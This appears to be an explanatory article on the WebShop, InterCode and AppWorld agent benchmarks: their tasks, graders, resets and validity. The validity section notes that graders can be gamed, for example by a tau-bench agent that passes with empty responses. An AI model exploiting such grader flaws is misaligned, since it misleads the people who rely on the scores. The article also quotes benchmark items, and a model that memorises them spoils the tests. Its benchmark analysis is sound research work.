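# WebShop, InterCode and AppWorld: what three benchmarks for interactive, tool-using agents test

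## What are interactive agent benchmarks, and why were these three built?

WebShop, InterCode and AppWorld are benchmarks for language-model agents. Each has a set of tasks and an automatic grader, and researchers use them to compare how well AI systems act on a computer. WebShop (2022) is a simulated online shop. InterCode (2023) gives the agent a command line, a database or a Python interpreter. AppWorld (2024) simulates everyday apps, including mail and payment services, which the agent operates by writing code.

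WebShop, InterCode and AppWorld are all interactive benchmarks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical survey, calls an evaluation interactive when the model's actions influence later states, observations or rewards. In a question-and-answer test, by contrast, a program compares the model's answer with a key, and nothing the model writes affects what it sees next. Realistic material doesn't make a test interactive. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, classes cached copies of websites as static environments because they give the agent no feedback to adjust to. WebShop also runs on stored product data, but its pages respond to searches and clicks.

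For example, suppose an agent is given the instruction "Move every PDF in the Downloads folder to a folder named Invoices." The agent is a language model together with the program around it, and it chooses actions step by step. The environment is the simulated computer. The agent's first action is a command that lists the contents of Downloads. The environment runs the command and returns nine file names, three of them PDFs. This list is the observation. The agent tries to move the three PDFs and gets an error because there is no Invoices folder. It creates the folder, moves the files and declares the task finished. The whole attempt, from the instruction to the final action, is one episode.

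The state includes every file on the machine, even those in folders the agent never opened. If the agent's command also moved a spreadsheet out of Downloads, the state changed, whether or not the agent observed it.

At the end, the grader checks the result and gives the episode a reward from 0 to 1. An agent that succeeds on only two of three PDFs might earn partial credit or nothing, depending on the grader's rule. The success rate is the share of episodes that earn the full reward of 1. For four episodes with rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the success rate is 50% and the average reward is 0.625.

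This grader does not check the agent's closing message. The AI company Anthropic also distinguishes between what an agent says and the outcome on its engineering blog. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the environment's database. When a task asks for information, the grader also checks the answer. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* distinguishes outcome-based evaluation, which looks at whether the agent reached the goal, from process-based evaluation, which also separates good successful attempts from clumsy ones. WebShop, InterCode and AppWorld are essentially outcome-based, so how the agent reaches the goal matters less.

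### The decision-process model

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, and Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, describe their environments with the same mathematical object, a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and not on how the environment arrived there. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation and may never see the full state. The model has six parts:

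- *U*, the instructions: requests in ordinary language, for a product in WebShop and for a piece of computer work in InterCode.
- *S*, the states: in WebShop a web page of one of four types (search, results, item, item detail), in InterCode the hidden condition of the system on which the code runs.
- *A*, the actions: a search query or a click on a labelled button in WebShop, code or the keyword "submit" in InterCode.
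- *O*, the observations: the page as the agent sees it, or the output of the code.
- *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, the transition function, which gives the state that follows an action.
- *R*, the reward function, which takes the final state and the final action and gives a number from 0 to 1.

An episode is a loop through these parts. At step *t*, the agent has the instruction and the observations so far, and picks an action *a*ₜ. The environment computes the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and returns a new observation. The loop ends when the agent clicks "Buy" in WebShop or submits in InterCode, and *R* produces a reward only at that point. InterCode also defines an action as "admissible" only if the environment can parse and execute it, and reports the percentage of inadmissible actions alongside the success rate.

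Both papers write the reward *R* as a function of state and action alone. Strictly, it must also depend on the instruction, since the same purchase can be right for one customer and wrong for another. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a later paper on training agents, uses the same six parts but defines the reward over instructions and states.

WebShop's transitions are deterministic, so the same query always returns the same results. If two episodes of the same task end differently, the cause is the agent's choices, not chance in the environment. WebShop is also only partially observable, so the agent needs memory. An agent comparing two jackets sees one item page at a time and must remember the first jacket's price while it reads about the second. Yao and colleagues list long-term memory for comparison and backtracking among the research challenges that WebShop poses.

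*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent on AppWorld, describes the same loop in simpler notation. An episode is an alternating sequence *a*₁, *e*₁, *a*₂, *e*₂ and so on, where each *a* is the agent's reasoning and code and each *e* is the feedback from execution. The sequence stops when the agent ends it or reaches the limit on turns or text. Unit tests, small programs that each check one condition, then evaluate the episode. The agent does not see these tests and may take dozens of turns before they run.

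### The gap behind each benchmark

Shunyu Yao, Howard Chen, John Yang and Karthik Narasimhan built WebShop at Princeton University in 2022, both to train agents and to test them. Existing interactive environments, such as games, let an agent act, but their language was narrow and they were hard to enlarge. Language datasets were large but static. Yao and colleagues wanted an environment with realistic language that researchers could collect at scale, and with feedback that a program could compute, so that agents could learn without constant human judgement. Earlier web tasks did not meet all of these requirements. WikiNav allowed an agent only to follow links or stop. World of Bits used mouse clicks and keystrokes, usually on a handful of pages. WebGPT, which searched the web to answer questions, relied on human feedback. In WebShop, the language comes from real product pages and from requests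 written by crowd workers, and a program can compare the agent's purchase with the request.

InterCode came from Princeton a year later, and three of its four authors (Yang, Narasimhan and Yao) had also worked on WebShop, which helps to explain the shared formal model. InterCode was a response to the standard coding test, in which a model reads an instruction, writes a program once and receives a score. Many such tests ran the program only to grade it and never returned the output to the model, so a single typing error could make an otherwise sound answer fail. Human programmers run their code and correct it as they work. Other researchers had begun to feed execution results back to models, but Yang and colleagues objected that each group used its own compilers, feedback signals and assumptions, which made the methods hard to compare. InterCode provides a common setting that reuses instructions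 and reference answers from existing static datasets and runs the agent's code inside Docker containers, which are isolated and reproducible virtual systems.

Because of this origin, the setting can be interactive even when the task itself requires little interaction. A short programming exercise is still short when the model can run its code before submitting it, and some of InterCode's Python exercises may need no interaction at all.

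Harsh Trivedi and colleagues presented AppWorld in 2024 at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They saw a gap in existing tests of tool use, which needed only simple sequences of calls to an application programming interface (API), the set of commands one program uses to operate another. Two years earlier, Yao and colleagues had made a related complaint, classing datasets for generating API calls as tasks that involve a single decision. The *AppWorld* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes tasks that require "rich and interactive coding" in a simulated world of apps and about 100 people. *Position* (2026), which uses AppWorld for its experiments, explains that this involves code with loops and conditions, and calls whose inputs come from the outputs of earlier calls. A task uses 9.5 APIs on average. For example, an agent that must split a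 bill among the people on a trip cannot write every call in advance, because it first has to find out who went.

### Task validity and outcome validity

A score on any of these benchmarks supports a conclusion about an agent's competence only if the tasks and the grader are sound. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide this requirement in two. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

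Their example of failed task validity is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests under a company's rules. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a competent agent should recognise this and refuse. But the grader counts an unchanged database as success, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

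SWE-bench Verified shows how outcome validity fails. Agents repair reported problems in real software, and the grader runs unit tests on each repair. The tests can miss important edge cases, so a repair may pass while the problem remains. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found wrong repairs passing on 5.2% of the tasks, and they report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect as a result.

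The two concepts can overlap. In their detailed findings, Zhu and colleagues also list the τ-bench flaw under outcome validity, because they consider an unchanged database too trivial a state to serve as the correct answer. Errors can also lower an agent's score. In OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a desktop computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, and one leading agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low.

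These definitions come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, whose third part covers how developers report results. Zhu and colleagues based the checklist on a review of 17 agent benchmarks, published reports of benchmark flaws, established practice in fields such as software testing, and their own experience developing benchmarks. They chose the 17 because major AI companies had used them for models released between January 2024 and March 2025, or because they had won academic awards. When they applied the checklist to ten of the 17, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in reporting in all ten.

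WebShop, InterCode and AppWorld are not among the 17 benchmarks, so the checklist provides criteria for judging them but no assessment of them. Some of its items apply directly. For graders that compare final states, for instance, Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every state a correct solution could produce, also checking parts of the environment the task should leave alone, and ensuring that trivial changes are not enough to pass.

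Another item recommends an automatic solver to show that the tasks work as configured, and the three benchmarks do fairly well on this. Yang and colleagues ran InterCode's reference commands for Bash and SQL in the environment and confirmed that they earned a reward of 1. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), an extension of AppWorld in which the agent must also consult a user, reports that each AppWorld task template comes with a program that solves its tasks. WebShop has no such solver, but its crowd workers wrote each request while looking at a real product, so at least one suitable purchase should exist. These measures guard against impossible tasks but not against shortcuts, for which the details of each grader matter.

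| Benchmark | Domain | Kind of action | What is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Shopping on a simulated website | Search query or click on a labelled button | The purchased product, compared with the request |
| InterCode (Bash) | Linux command line | Shell command | Latest output and changes to files |
| InterCode (SQL) | Database | Database query | Latest output |
| InterCode (Python) | Python interpreter | Python code | The submitted function, through unit tests |
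| AppWorld | Everyday apps | Python code that calls the apps' APIs | Final state of the apps' databases, and the answer if the task asks for one |

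## What does an agent have to do in each benchmark?

A WebShop agent buys one product, and an episode can be over in three actions. An InterCode agent runs code until it decides to submit, and Yang and colleagues usually allowed it at most ten turns. An AppWorld task can take hundreds of API calls, although a short program can make many of them at once. The benchmarks also draw their instructions from different places:

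| Benchmark | Source of the instructions | Tasks | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Crowd workers, each describing a real product | 12,087 | 10,587 training, 1,000 development, 500 test |
| InterCode (Bash) | NL2Bash, with edits | 200 | No training set |
| InterCode (SQL) | Spider's development set, unchanged | 1,034 | No training set |
| InterCode (Python) | MBPP, unchanged | 117 | No training set |
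| InterCode (capture the flag) | picoCTF puzzles | 100 | No training set |
| AppWorld | 250 scenarios with three variants each | 750 | 105 training, 60 development, 168 normal test, 417 challenge test |

### WebShop: search, compare, buy

Yao and colleagues stocked WebShop with 1,181,436 products scraped from amazon.com, in five categories: fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. The text for each product averages about 263 words. Some products have options, such as size or colour, which the agent should select before buying.

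In WebShop, the agent starts on the search page and types a query in its own words. This is the only one of the four page types where it can search. On the others it can only click buttons, an action called "choose". The query leads to the results page, where clicking a product's title opens the item page. There the agent can select options, click "Buy" or open an item-detail page with the description or overview. It can also go back, or return to the search page and try another query.

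In WebShop, each query returns 50 products, ten to a page. The search engine ranks products by the words they share with the query, so a sensible query can still miss a suitable product if the seller described it in different words. Human shoppers use a web browser, while models receive a simplified text version that keeps the product information and clickable buttons but drops most of the page's code.

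In one of the paper's example episodes, the request is for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that are easy to install. A human shopper took eight actions:

1. Search for "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height white shades".
2. Open a product by Calyx.
3. Go back to the search page.
4. Search for "66 x 66 blackout shades".
5. Open a product by Milin.
6. Select the size 66"w x 66"h.
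7. Select the option "cordless bottom up-blackout-white".
8. Buy.

The second query is better because sellers often abbreviate, writing "w", "h" and an inch mark where the request has "width", "height" and "inches". The shopper could only learn this from the first set of results. The size and colour also mattered, since the same Milin listing covers shades that would not fit the window.

Yao and colleagues' trained agent took three actions on the same request. It searched for shades 65 inches wide (the request was for 66), opened a product and bought it without selecting a size or colour. Buying this quickly was typical of agents after reinforcement learning (training in which the agent learns from its rewards), when their episodes became about half as long. Expert human shoppers visited an average of 11.3 pages per episode, and 114 in the longest.

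A human took 17 actions on another request, for a hand-painted pillow cover with a ginkgo design. They opened one product, looked at several others and then went back to the first.

#### How the instructions came about

Yao and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a real product, with its title, category, tags and options, and wrote a request that should lead a shopping assistant to it. In the guidelines' example, the product is an eye mask with tags for its ingredients and effects and a choice of colours and sizes, and the request asks for a large, blue hyaluronic acid eye patch that works on dark circles. Workers had to include at least one tag and, where the product had any, one option, and were not supposed to copy the whole title. Each request also includes a maximum price above the target product's price.

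The people who wrote WebShop's requests already knew which product the agent had to find. Some of the words in a request come straight from the listing, whereas real shoppers often don't know what sellers call the thing they want. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, some options are so specific, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", that an agent could use them to find the product and ignore the rest of the request. Other details, such as "easy to use", are so generic that they hardly narrow the search.

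Even so, copying the request into the search bar often fails to find the target. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the target appeared on the first results page in nearly a third of cases, but in more than half it was not among the 50 results.

### InterCode: look around, run code, submit

Yang and colleagues could reuse static datasets because an InterCode task needs only an instruction and a reference answer or "gold command" that produces the correct result.

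One question in Spider, a dataset of questions about databases, is "What are the names and grades for each high schooler?" In a static test, the model writes only one query. It might reasonably ask for the columns "name" and "grade" from a table named "high_schoolers", but the query fails because the table is named "highschooler". In InterCode, the agent gets the error message back. It can then run SHOW TABLES to list the tables in the database and DESC to list the columns of one table. Once it has the right names, it can easily write the query.

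The question is the same in both versions. The agent has to look up the names because InterCode does not, by default, provide the database's schema, the description of its tables and columns. Even an agent skilled at writing SQL could not otherwise know that this database has a table whose name contains no underscore or plural.

A longer episode shows how the steps build on each other. The question is which television channel shows the series with the episode "A Love of a Lifetime", and the answer should be the channel's series name. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, took seven actions:

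1. It listed the tables and found "cartoon", "tv_channel" and "tv_series".
2. It listed the columns of "tv_series" and found one named "Channel".
3. It looked up the episode in that table and got the channel number 700.
4. It searched "tv_channel" for a "channel_number" of 700, and got an error because no such column exists.
5. It listed the columns of "tv_channel" and found "id".
6. It repeated the search with "id" and got "Sky Radio".
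7. It submitted.

The gold command does all this in one query that joins the two tables. The agent got the answer with simple queries, using the result of each in the next. Its prompt used ReAct, a method in which the model writes its reasoning before each action. With a plainer prompt, the same model first queried two invented tables, "table1" and "table2", and was still getting column names wrong when its ten turns ran out.

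In the InterCode experiments, Yang and colleagues cut each observation off at 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the models could take in only a limited amount of text. In the plainer setup, called "Try Again", the agent also saw its current reward after every command, which a person at a real terminal would not see.

#### Bash and Python tasks

The 200 Bash tasks took more work to prepare than the SQL ones. Bash is the language of the Linux command line, and NL2Bash pairs English descriptions with Bash commands. Many descriptions were too vague to carry out because they did not refer to files on any particular machine. Yang and colleagues selected commands from NL2Bash that combine at least four utilities, removed those that would not run in their setup, and added specific file and folder names to the descriptions. They also built three file systems for the tasks, with nested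 folders, hidden files and awkward file names. A fourth group of tasks works on any file system.

In a Bash task, the agent has to either find information, such as the number of files in a folder, or make a change, such as moving a folder or setting permissions. It often has to find out what is in a folder before it can act, but it has less to discover than in a SQL task. The instruction usually gives a starting path and often contains a word that points to the right command.

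The instructions are not always clear, though. One is to "Count md5sum" of all the Python files in a folder and its subfolders. The program md5sum computes a file's checksum, a short code that identifies its contents. GPT-3.5 understandably began by counting, and got 4. The gold command instead computes a checksum for every file, sorts the list and computes a single checksum of the result. By its fourth command the model had written almost the same thing, but little in the instruction suggested this approach.

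The 117 Python tasks come from MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. The agent receives a function's name and a description of what the function should do. It can write the function, test it on cases it makes up, install extra packages, and submit the result. Unlike an SQL agent, it doesn't have to look up hidden names.

#### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent looks for a hidden string of text, the "flag", by finding weaknesses in a program or clues in a file. Yang and colleagues took their puzzles from picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. The table above gives 100 puzzles, the figure in the section of the paper that introduces the set. The paragraph on limitations mentions only four, but that figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the same paragraph promises a larger dataset.

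These puzzles depend on interaction more than any other task in InterCode. In the paper's example, GPT-4 has to find a text file on a disk image, which is a copy of an entire disk in one file. A hint mentions Sleuth Kit, a forensic toolkit. GPT-4 installs the toolkit and lists the sections of the disk, which shows that a Linux section begins at position 2048. It lists the files there but does not see the one it needs, so it searches the subfolders too, which produces far too much output to read. GPT-4 then filters the output for the file's name to get the file's number, opens the file and submits the flag. It did not solve the puzzle without the hint.

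The example suggests that the puzzle tests whether an agent can choose each command using what the previous one revealed, since no one could write the whole sequence in advance. But it is a single episode with a helpful hint, and Yang and colleagues ran their main model comparisons only on Bash and SQL.

### AppWorld: write programs that operate apps

AppWorld has nine everyday apps, which *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models as agents, lists as Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, Phone and a file system. All are simulated, so no real money moves and no real person receives an email. The agent also has two helper apps: ApiDocs, which contains the documentation, and Supervisor, which provides its user's passwords and other details. The roughly 100 simulated people have accounts, messages and payment histories, and *Position* notes that some are related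 or live together. An instruction can mention the user's roommates without naming them, so the agent has to find out who they are.

The apps have 457 APIs in total. At each step, the agent writes a block of Python code that can call any of these APIs, and then sees whatever the code prints or the error it causes. Variables remain available from one block to the next. When the agent has finished, it calls a function in Supervisor to mark the task complete, and includes the answer if the user asked a question.

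Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* in which each call is simple, but the calls only work in one order. The user wants to publicly request $13 from a friend named Stacy on the payment app Venmo, with a note about yesterday's meal. The agent gets the user's password from Supervisor and logs in to Venmo, which returns an access token, a string of characters that later calls must include. It uses the token to search the user's contacts for Stacy and saves her user ID. Then it creates the public request with the amount and note, and marks the task complete.

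Other tasks need information from more than one app. In a prompt from *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), the user wants to send a woman three times the amount they sent her on her last birthday. The plan in the prompt begins by logging in to Phone and Venmo. The agent would need to find her birthday in the Phone contacts, find the payment made on that date in the Venmo history, and triple the amount.

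#### Loops and conditions

*Position* mentions a task in which the user asks for the most-liked song in their Spotify playlists. The agent has to list the playlists, look up the number of likes for every song in them and pick the song with the most. Spotify's API returns long lists one page at a time. An agent that reads only the first page may return the wrong song without getting an error message.

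*JudgeMix* (2026) uses a second model to judge an AppWorld agent's steps, and its instructions to the judge summarize this kind of mistake well. The agent's code should go through all the relevant items and pages, and the agent should not assume that the item it needs is at the top of a list. Inputs should come from the task, the documentation or earlier results, so the agent should not make up a user ID, for example. It should also not mark the task complete too early.

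Another task in the *Agent Memory Distillation* prompt combines all of this. It involves SimpleNote, Phone and Venmo, and it ends with an instruction to make private Venmo payments or requests "accordingly". Suppose the note lists who owes whom after a group trip. In simplified Python, with made-up function names, the core of a solution would be:

```
for debt in debts_from_note:
    person = find_in_phone_contacts(debt.name)
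    if debt.is_owed_to_user:
        request_on_venmo(person, debt.amount, private=True)
    else:
        pay_on_venmo(person, debt.amount, private=True)
```

The loop handles every person on the list, and the condition determines which way the money goes. The agent has to read the note and work out its format before it can write this code, because debts might appear as a table, a list or plain sentences. If it gets the condition backwards, every call will still run without an error, but the user will pay the people who owe them money.

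#### How large the tasks are

Levy, Shlomov and colleagues (2026), in *TabAgent*, report the size of the tasks in AppWorld's two test sets:

| Per task | Normal set, average | Normal set, maximum | Challenge set, average | Challenge set, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Different APIs | 8.2 | 17 | 10.5 | 26 |
| API calls | 42.5 | 244 | 46.8 | 649 |

The tasks in AppWorld's challenge set are only slightly larger on average, but the largest are much larger. They are also harder because each involves at least one app that does not appear in the training tasks, so the agent has to learn that app from its documentation during the episode. WebShop has no equivalent. Yao and colleagues divided its instructions at random, so the test requests resemble the training requests.

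*ProST* lists 105 tasks in the normal test set. This must be a mistake, since the four sets would then add up to 687 instead of 750. Levy and colleagues' figure of 168 gives the correct total.

An AppWorld agent can make 649 API calls without deciding on each one separately. If a user has 600 songs, for example, four lines of code can look up all of them. In WebShop, by contrast, the model has to choose each click. The number of different APIs is probably a better guide than the number of calls to how much an AppWorld agent has to work out, since each API has its own inputs and documentation.

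### What makes the tasks hard

In WebShop, the agent has to find suitable products and then recognise the right one. To separate these two steps, Yao and colleagues used a program called the Choice oracle. Given a single search query, it checks every result, tries every combination of options and buys the best match, using product data that agents cannot see. It succeeded 85.4% of the time with the unedited instruction as its query, and 87.8% with the last query that expert shoppers had used. The experts themselves, who did not have the hidden data, succeeded 59.6% of the time.

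When the query is the full instruction, the target product is missing from the results more than half the time, but another product that fits the request is usually there. Matching products to the request is therefore harder than searching for them. For example, one request asks for sneakers that are good in rainy weather and have puffy soles, which correspond to the tags "waterproof" and "soft sole". The agent has to recognize these matches on a page full of other text, then pick the right option from a list. Better searching still helps a real agent, because the oracle needs hundreds or thousands of steps and no agent would check every result.

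In InterCode, the difficulty is writing a correct command for a system the agent does not know. Yang and colleagues found that this difficulty takes different forms in SQL and Bash. SQL questions rarely hint at which tables are involved, so the agent has to find them before it can write a correct query. GPT-3.5 tended to guess at a query in its first turn, and 60.3% of its second actions were attempts to look up tables or columns. In Bash, the agent more often knows which utilities to use but has to find the right settings and pass one utility's output to the next correctly.

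InterCode is more forgiving than WebShop because it returns error messages, whereas a WebShop shopper who picks the wrong shades gets no warning. But the models did not always use these messages well. In later turns they often repeated a failed command or changed it slightly when they needed to look at the data again or divide the problem up. Yang and colleagues, who tried 15 of the SQL tasks themselves, tended to divide the problem, while the models usually tried to write the whole answer as one command. To find the average weight of the most popular dog breed, for instance, a person might first find the breed and then use it in a second query.

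AppWorld combines these difficulties and adds coordination. The agent has to find the right API among hundreds, write correct code for it, and keep track of tokens, IDs and partial results across many steps. *Position* describes an agent that was looking for the user's most-liked song when Spotify refused it access. The agent repeated the same failed attempt 30 times without getting past the login.

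Logging in is usually easier than the middle of a task, however. When *ProST* trained small models on successful AppWorld episodes in the ordinary way, the models made more errors in the middle of a task than at its beginning or end. The beginning is mostly logging in and the end is marking the task complete, and both are much the same in every task. In the middle, the agent has to combine data from different apps, and a wrong user ID or an incomplete list can spoil everything that follows.

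## What can the agent change, and how is the world reset?

How much harm a mistake does depends on which changes persist from one action to the next. A WebShop agent that opens the wrong product can go back to the results, but an AppWorld agent that pays the wrong person cannot take the payment back. If changes also persist between episodes, the next agent faces a slightly different task, and its score depends partly on what happened in earlier episodes.

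### WebShop: only the purchase is final

Yao and colleagues define a WebShop state as a web page. In their list of transitions, selecting an option on an item page leads back to an item page, so the selected options must count as part of the page. The agent can change little else. No action alters the catalogue, and there is no basket to fill or order to cancel.

The reward depends only on the purchase, so an agent that opens ten unsuitable products before buying the right one gets the same reward as an agent that goes straight to it. Browsing errors only use up steps, but this can be serious when the step limit is tight, because an agent that runs out of steps buys nothing and gets no reward. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, allowed 25 steps per episode, after a trial with 15 steps in which an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B ran out in 80% of episodes.

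Liao and Liang studied which single change to a failed episode would most help the agent. For an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, they took 60 failed WebShop episodes and went back to three points in each, all with at least five steps left. At each point they tried different actions and let the agent continue. Only 63 of the 2,251 actions settled the outcome at once, for example by buying something. When they used the agent's own trial runs to choose the best replacement, its average reward rose by 0.146. So at least some of these failures could still have been avoided well into the episode.

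#### Random prices

WebShop's transitions and search engine are deterministic within a single run. However, Liao and Liang report that the original code sets prices and price limits at random each time it starts, so a restart may change a product's price or the price limit in a request.

For example, suppose a request is for a hand-painted pillow cover under $40, and the agent buys one that fits the description and costs $38. After a restart, the cover might cost $43, or the limit might be $30. Either way, the same purchase would exceed the limit and lose the credit for price. Only the product for which the crowd worker wrote the request avoids this risk, because its price is always below the limit.

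A new price limit also changes the instruction the model reads and might lead it to write a different query. Researchers therefore can't compare two runs task by task unless both used the same prices. Over 500 test tasks, most of the differences probably cancel out, but a small gap between two agents' average scores could still come partly from the prices.

The remedy is to set a seed, a number that makes a random generator produce the same sequence every time. Liao and Liang did this and found that repeating the same actions reproduced every page exactly, even in a separate process. They checked random sequences of clicks and all 180 points in their study. With a seed, researchers can return WebShop to any point in an episode by repeating the actions that led to it.

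Seeding the environment doesn't remove the randomness in the model, so an agent may fail at a task and then succeed on a second attempt from the same page. Even seeding the model may not make its output repeatable. Liao and Liang lost some of their results from ALFWorld, a simulated household, and generated them again with the same seeds and code. One estimate changed from 0.074 to 0.071 because the software running the model did not reproduce its output exactly.

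### InterCode: a reset for each system

InterCode runs the agent's code on a working system inside a Docker container, so the agent can damage that system but not the host computer. Before each episode, the framework loads the task, restores the container and starts a new log. Each environment defines its own restore function, because a file system and a database need different methods.

#### Bash: git restores the files

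A short script creates the folders and text files for the Bash tasks. It produces the same files every time, and researchers can switch between file systems by changing one line of the container's setup file.

The agent can create, move, overwrite and delete these files, and it has no undo command. If it deletes a folder it was supposed to move, it has no backup. Yang and colleagues use git, a program that records versions of files, to track changes across the whole container and to reverse them:

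1. Git stores a snapshot of the original files.
2. After the agent has acted, `git status -s` lists every file that it added, changed or deleted. The grader uses this list.
3. Before the next episode, `git reset --hard` restores the files in the snapshot, and `git clean -fd` deletes any files and folders that were not in it.

Suppose an agent overwrites a text file by mistake and leaves a temporary file in another folder. Git lists both changes, restores the text file and removes the temporary one.

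Git does not restore everything the agent can change, though. It records whether a file is executable but ignores its other permissions, and some Bash tasks ask the agent to set permissions. If an agent stops other users from reading a file, git detects no change and leaves the new permission in place, which could change the answer to a later task that searches for files by their permissions. Git also doesn't stop background programs or restore files' modification times. Clearing all of this would require a new container. These gaps follow from how git works, and it is unclear whether they have affected any published score.

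Files persist between commands in InterCode, but other state, such as variables, may not. By default, InterCode passes each command to the container separately, and Docker runs each one in a new process. Unlike in an ordinary terminal, a variable set in one command would then be gone by the next, unless the environment has extra code to preserve it.

#### SQL: no reset

When the SQL container starts, a setup file creates 20 databases and fills them with records. All 1,034 questions require the agent only to read data, and none of the gold commands inserts, updates or deletes anything. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote no reset for this environment, though they note that one would be simple to add. But they gave the agent's account full privileges on every table, so the agent can still change the data.

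Consider the table "highschooler" from the earlier example. Suppose an agent that should list the students in the upper grades runs this command instead:

```
DELETE FROM highschooler WHERE grade = 9;
```

Each database has about 52 questions on average, so one command like this could affect dozens of later tasks. The effect depends on where the grader gets the correct answer:

- **From an undamaged copy of the database:** A later agent that writes a perfect query gets too few students and fails.
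- **From the damaged database:** The perfect query still matches, because the gold command also runs on the reduced table. But some wrong queries now match too. If a question asks for students above grade 9, an agent can leave out this condition and still get the right list.

Deleting the whole table would be worse, because every later query on it would produce an error message, which earns a reward of 0. No agent could then answer questions that depend on the table.

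An agent could also cause problems for later agents without deleting anything. It might save an intermediate result as a new table to break a hard question into steps. The next agent to list the database's tables would see the leftover table, which might confuse it or even reveal part of an answer.

To last, a stray write must also be committed, meaning that the database makes the change permanent. In MySQL, the database system InterCode uses, an uncommitted deletion of rows is undone when the connection closes, but creating or deleting an ordinary table commits automatically.

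Such accidents are probably rare, since an agent has little reason to change data to answer a question. But they would be hard to notice because the damage would appear as a wrong answer on a later task, and the results would depend on the order of the tasks. The simplest protection is a read-only account, so that the agent would get an error message if it tried to write and every question would remain answerable. Starting a fresh container for each episode would also work, but more slowly.

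#### Python: a simulated interpreter

Yang and colleagues wrote a small application that simulates a Python interpreter because they could not find a way to start a real one in the container that would both accept commands automatically and log every turn. The application relays the agent's code and the resulting output. Functions and installed packages remain available in later turns, as in an ordinary interpreter.

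The agent can do less harm here than in Bash or SQL because each exercise asks for one self-contained function. A clean start still matters, because an agent could otherwise call a helper function left in memory from an earlier exercise, and its code would work in the interpreter but fail anywhere else.

### AppWorld: shared records and separate copies

In AppWorld, changes persist in the Python interpreter's variables and the apps' databases. *ProST* reports that the databases contain 101 tables with 370,000 rows.

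A variable holds what an API returned at one moment, so it can go out of date. Suppose the agent saves a list of unpaid Venmo requests and then pays one. Venmo's database now shows that request as paid, but the agent's list still shows it as unpaid. If the agent relies on the list instead of querying Venmo again, it may try to pay twice.

Many API calls, such as searching contacts or listing songs, only read data, so the agent can repeat them safely. Other calls change linked records. A payment, for example, belongs in the histories of both the sender and the recipient. If the agent pays the wrong person and then requests the money back, the original payment remains, along with the new request. Both are collateral damage, meaning changes that the task did not call for, and can count against the agent in the tests on the final state.

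Loops make this more dangerous. The earlier program that settles debts after a group trip might pay two people and then stop with an error because the third person's name is misspelled in the note. If the agent corrects the name and reruns the whole loop, it will pay the first two people twice. A careful agent would first check the payment history and then continue from the third person. In InterCode's SQL tasks, by contrast, an agent can normally run a corrected query repeatedly without a problem.

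#### How each task gets its own world

When a program opens an AppWorld task by its identifier, AppWorld loads a copy of the databases in that task's starting state. The agent changes only this copy, and the next episode loads a new one. If an agent empties its user's Venmo account in one episode, the next episode is unaffected.

Researchers rely on the reset when they repeat tasks. To collect training examples, *ProST* had a model attempt 147 tasks at 20 randomness settings, for 2,940 attempts in all. If the payments from one attempt had remained, the next attempt at the same task would have started with the money already sent. A second model then rearranged the successful solutions for a team of agents without changing the code. The researchers ran the results in AppWorld again to check that they still worked, a check that makes sense only if the task starts from the same state each time.

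Pu and colleagues repeated tasks on a much larger scale. Their agent attempted each of 90 tasks 32 times per training step, for a total of 259,200 episodes over 90 steps. Many episodes ran at once on shared servers, where separate databases alone are not enough because one episode can use up memory that another needs or crash a process that both depend on. Pu and colleagues therefore isolated each episode's state, limited the memory of each worker process, and automatically repaired or replaced workers that malfunctioned.

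#### Server faults and agent failures

An AppWorld episode can crash because of the agent or because of the server. Pu and colleagues gave the episode a reward of 0, as for any wrong answer, if the agent wrote an endless loop, used up its own memory or corrupted only its own episode. They removed the episode before calculating any scores if the server caused the failure, for example when a worker crashed or the system shut one down because another episode had taken too much memory.

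The removal has to come first because of how the training works. The agent learns by comparing attempts at the same task. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a group has four attempts. Three succeed, and a server crash ends the fourth. If the crash counts as 0, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about 0.58, and the crashed attempt about −1.73. The agent learns to avoid whatever it was doing when the server crashed, even if it was about to succeed. If the program removes the crashed attempt first, the three remaining rewards are equal, so the group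 has no effect on training.

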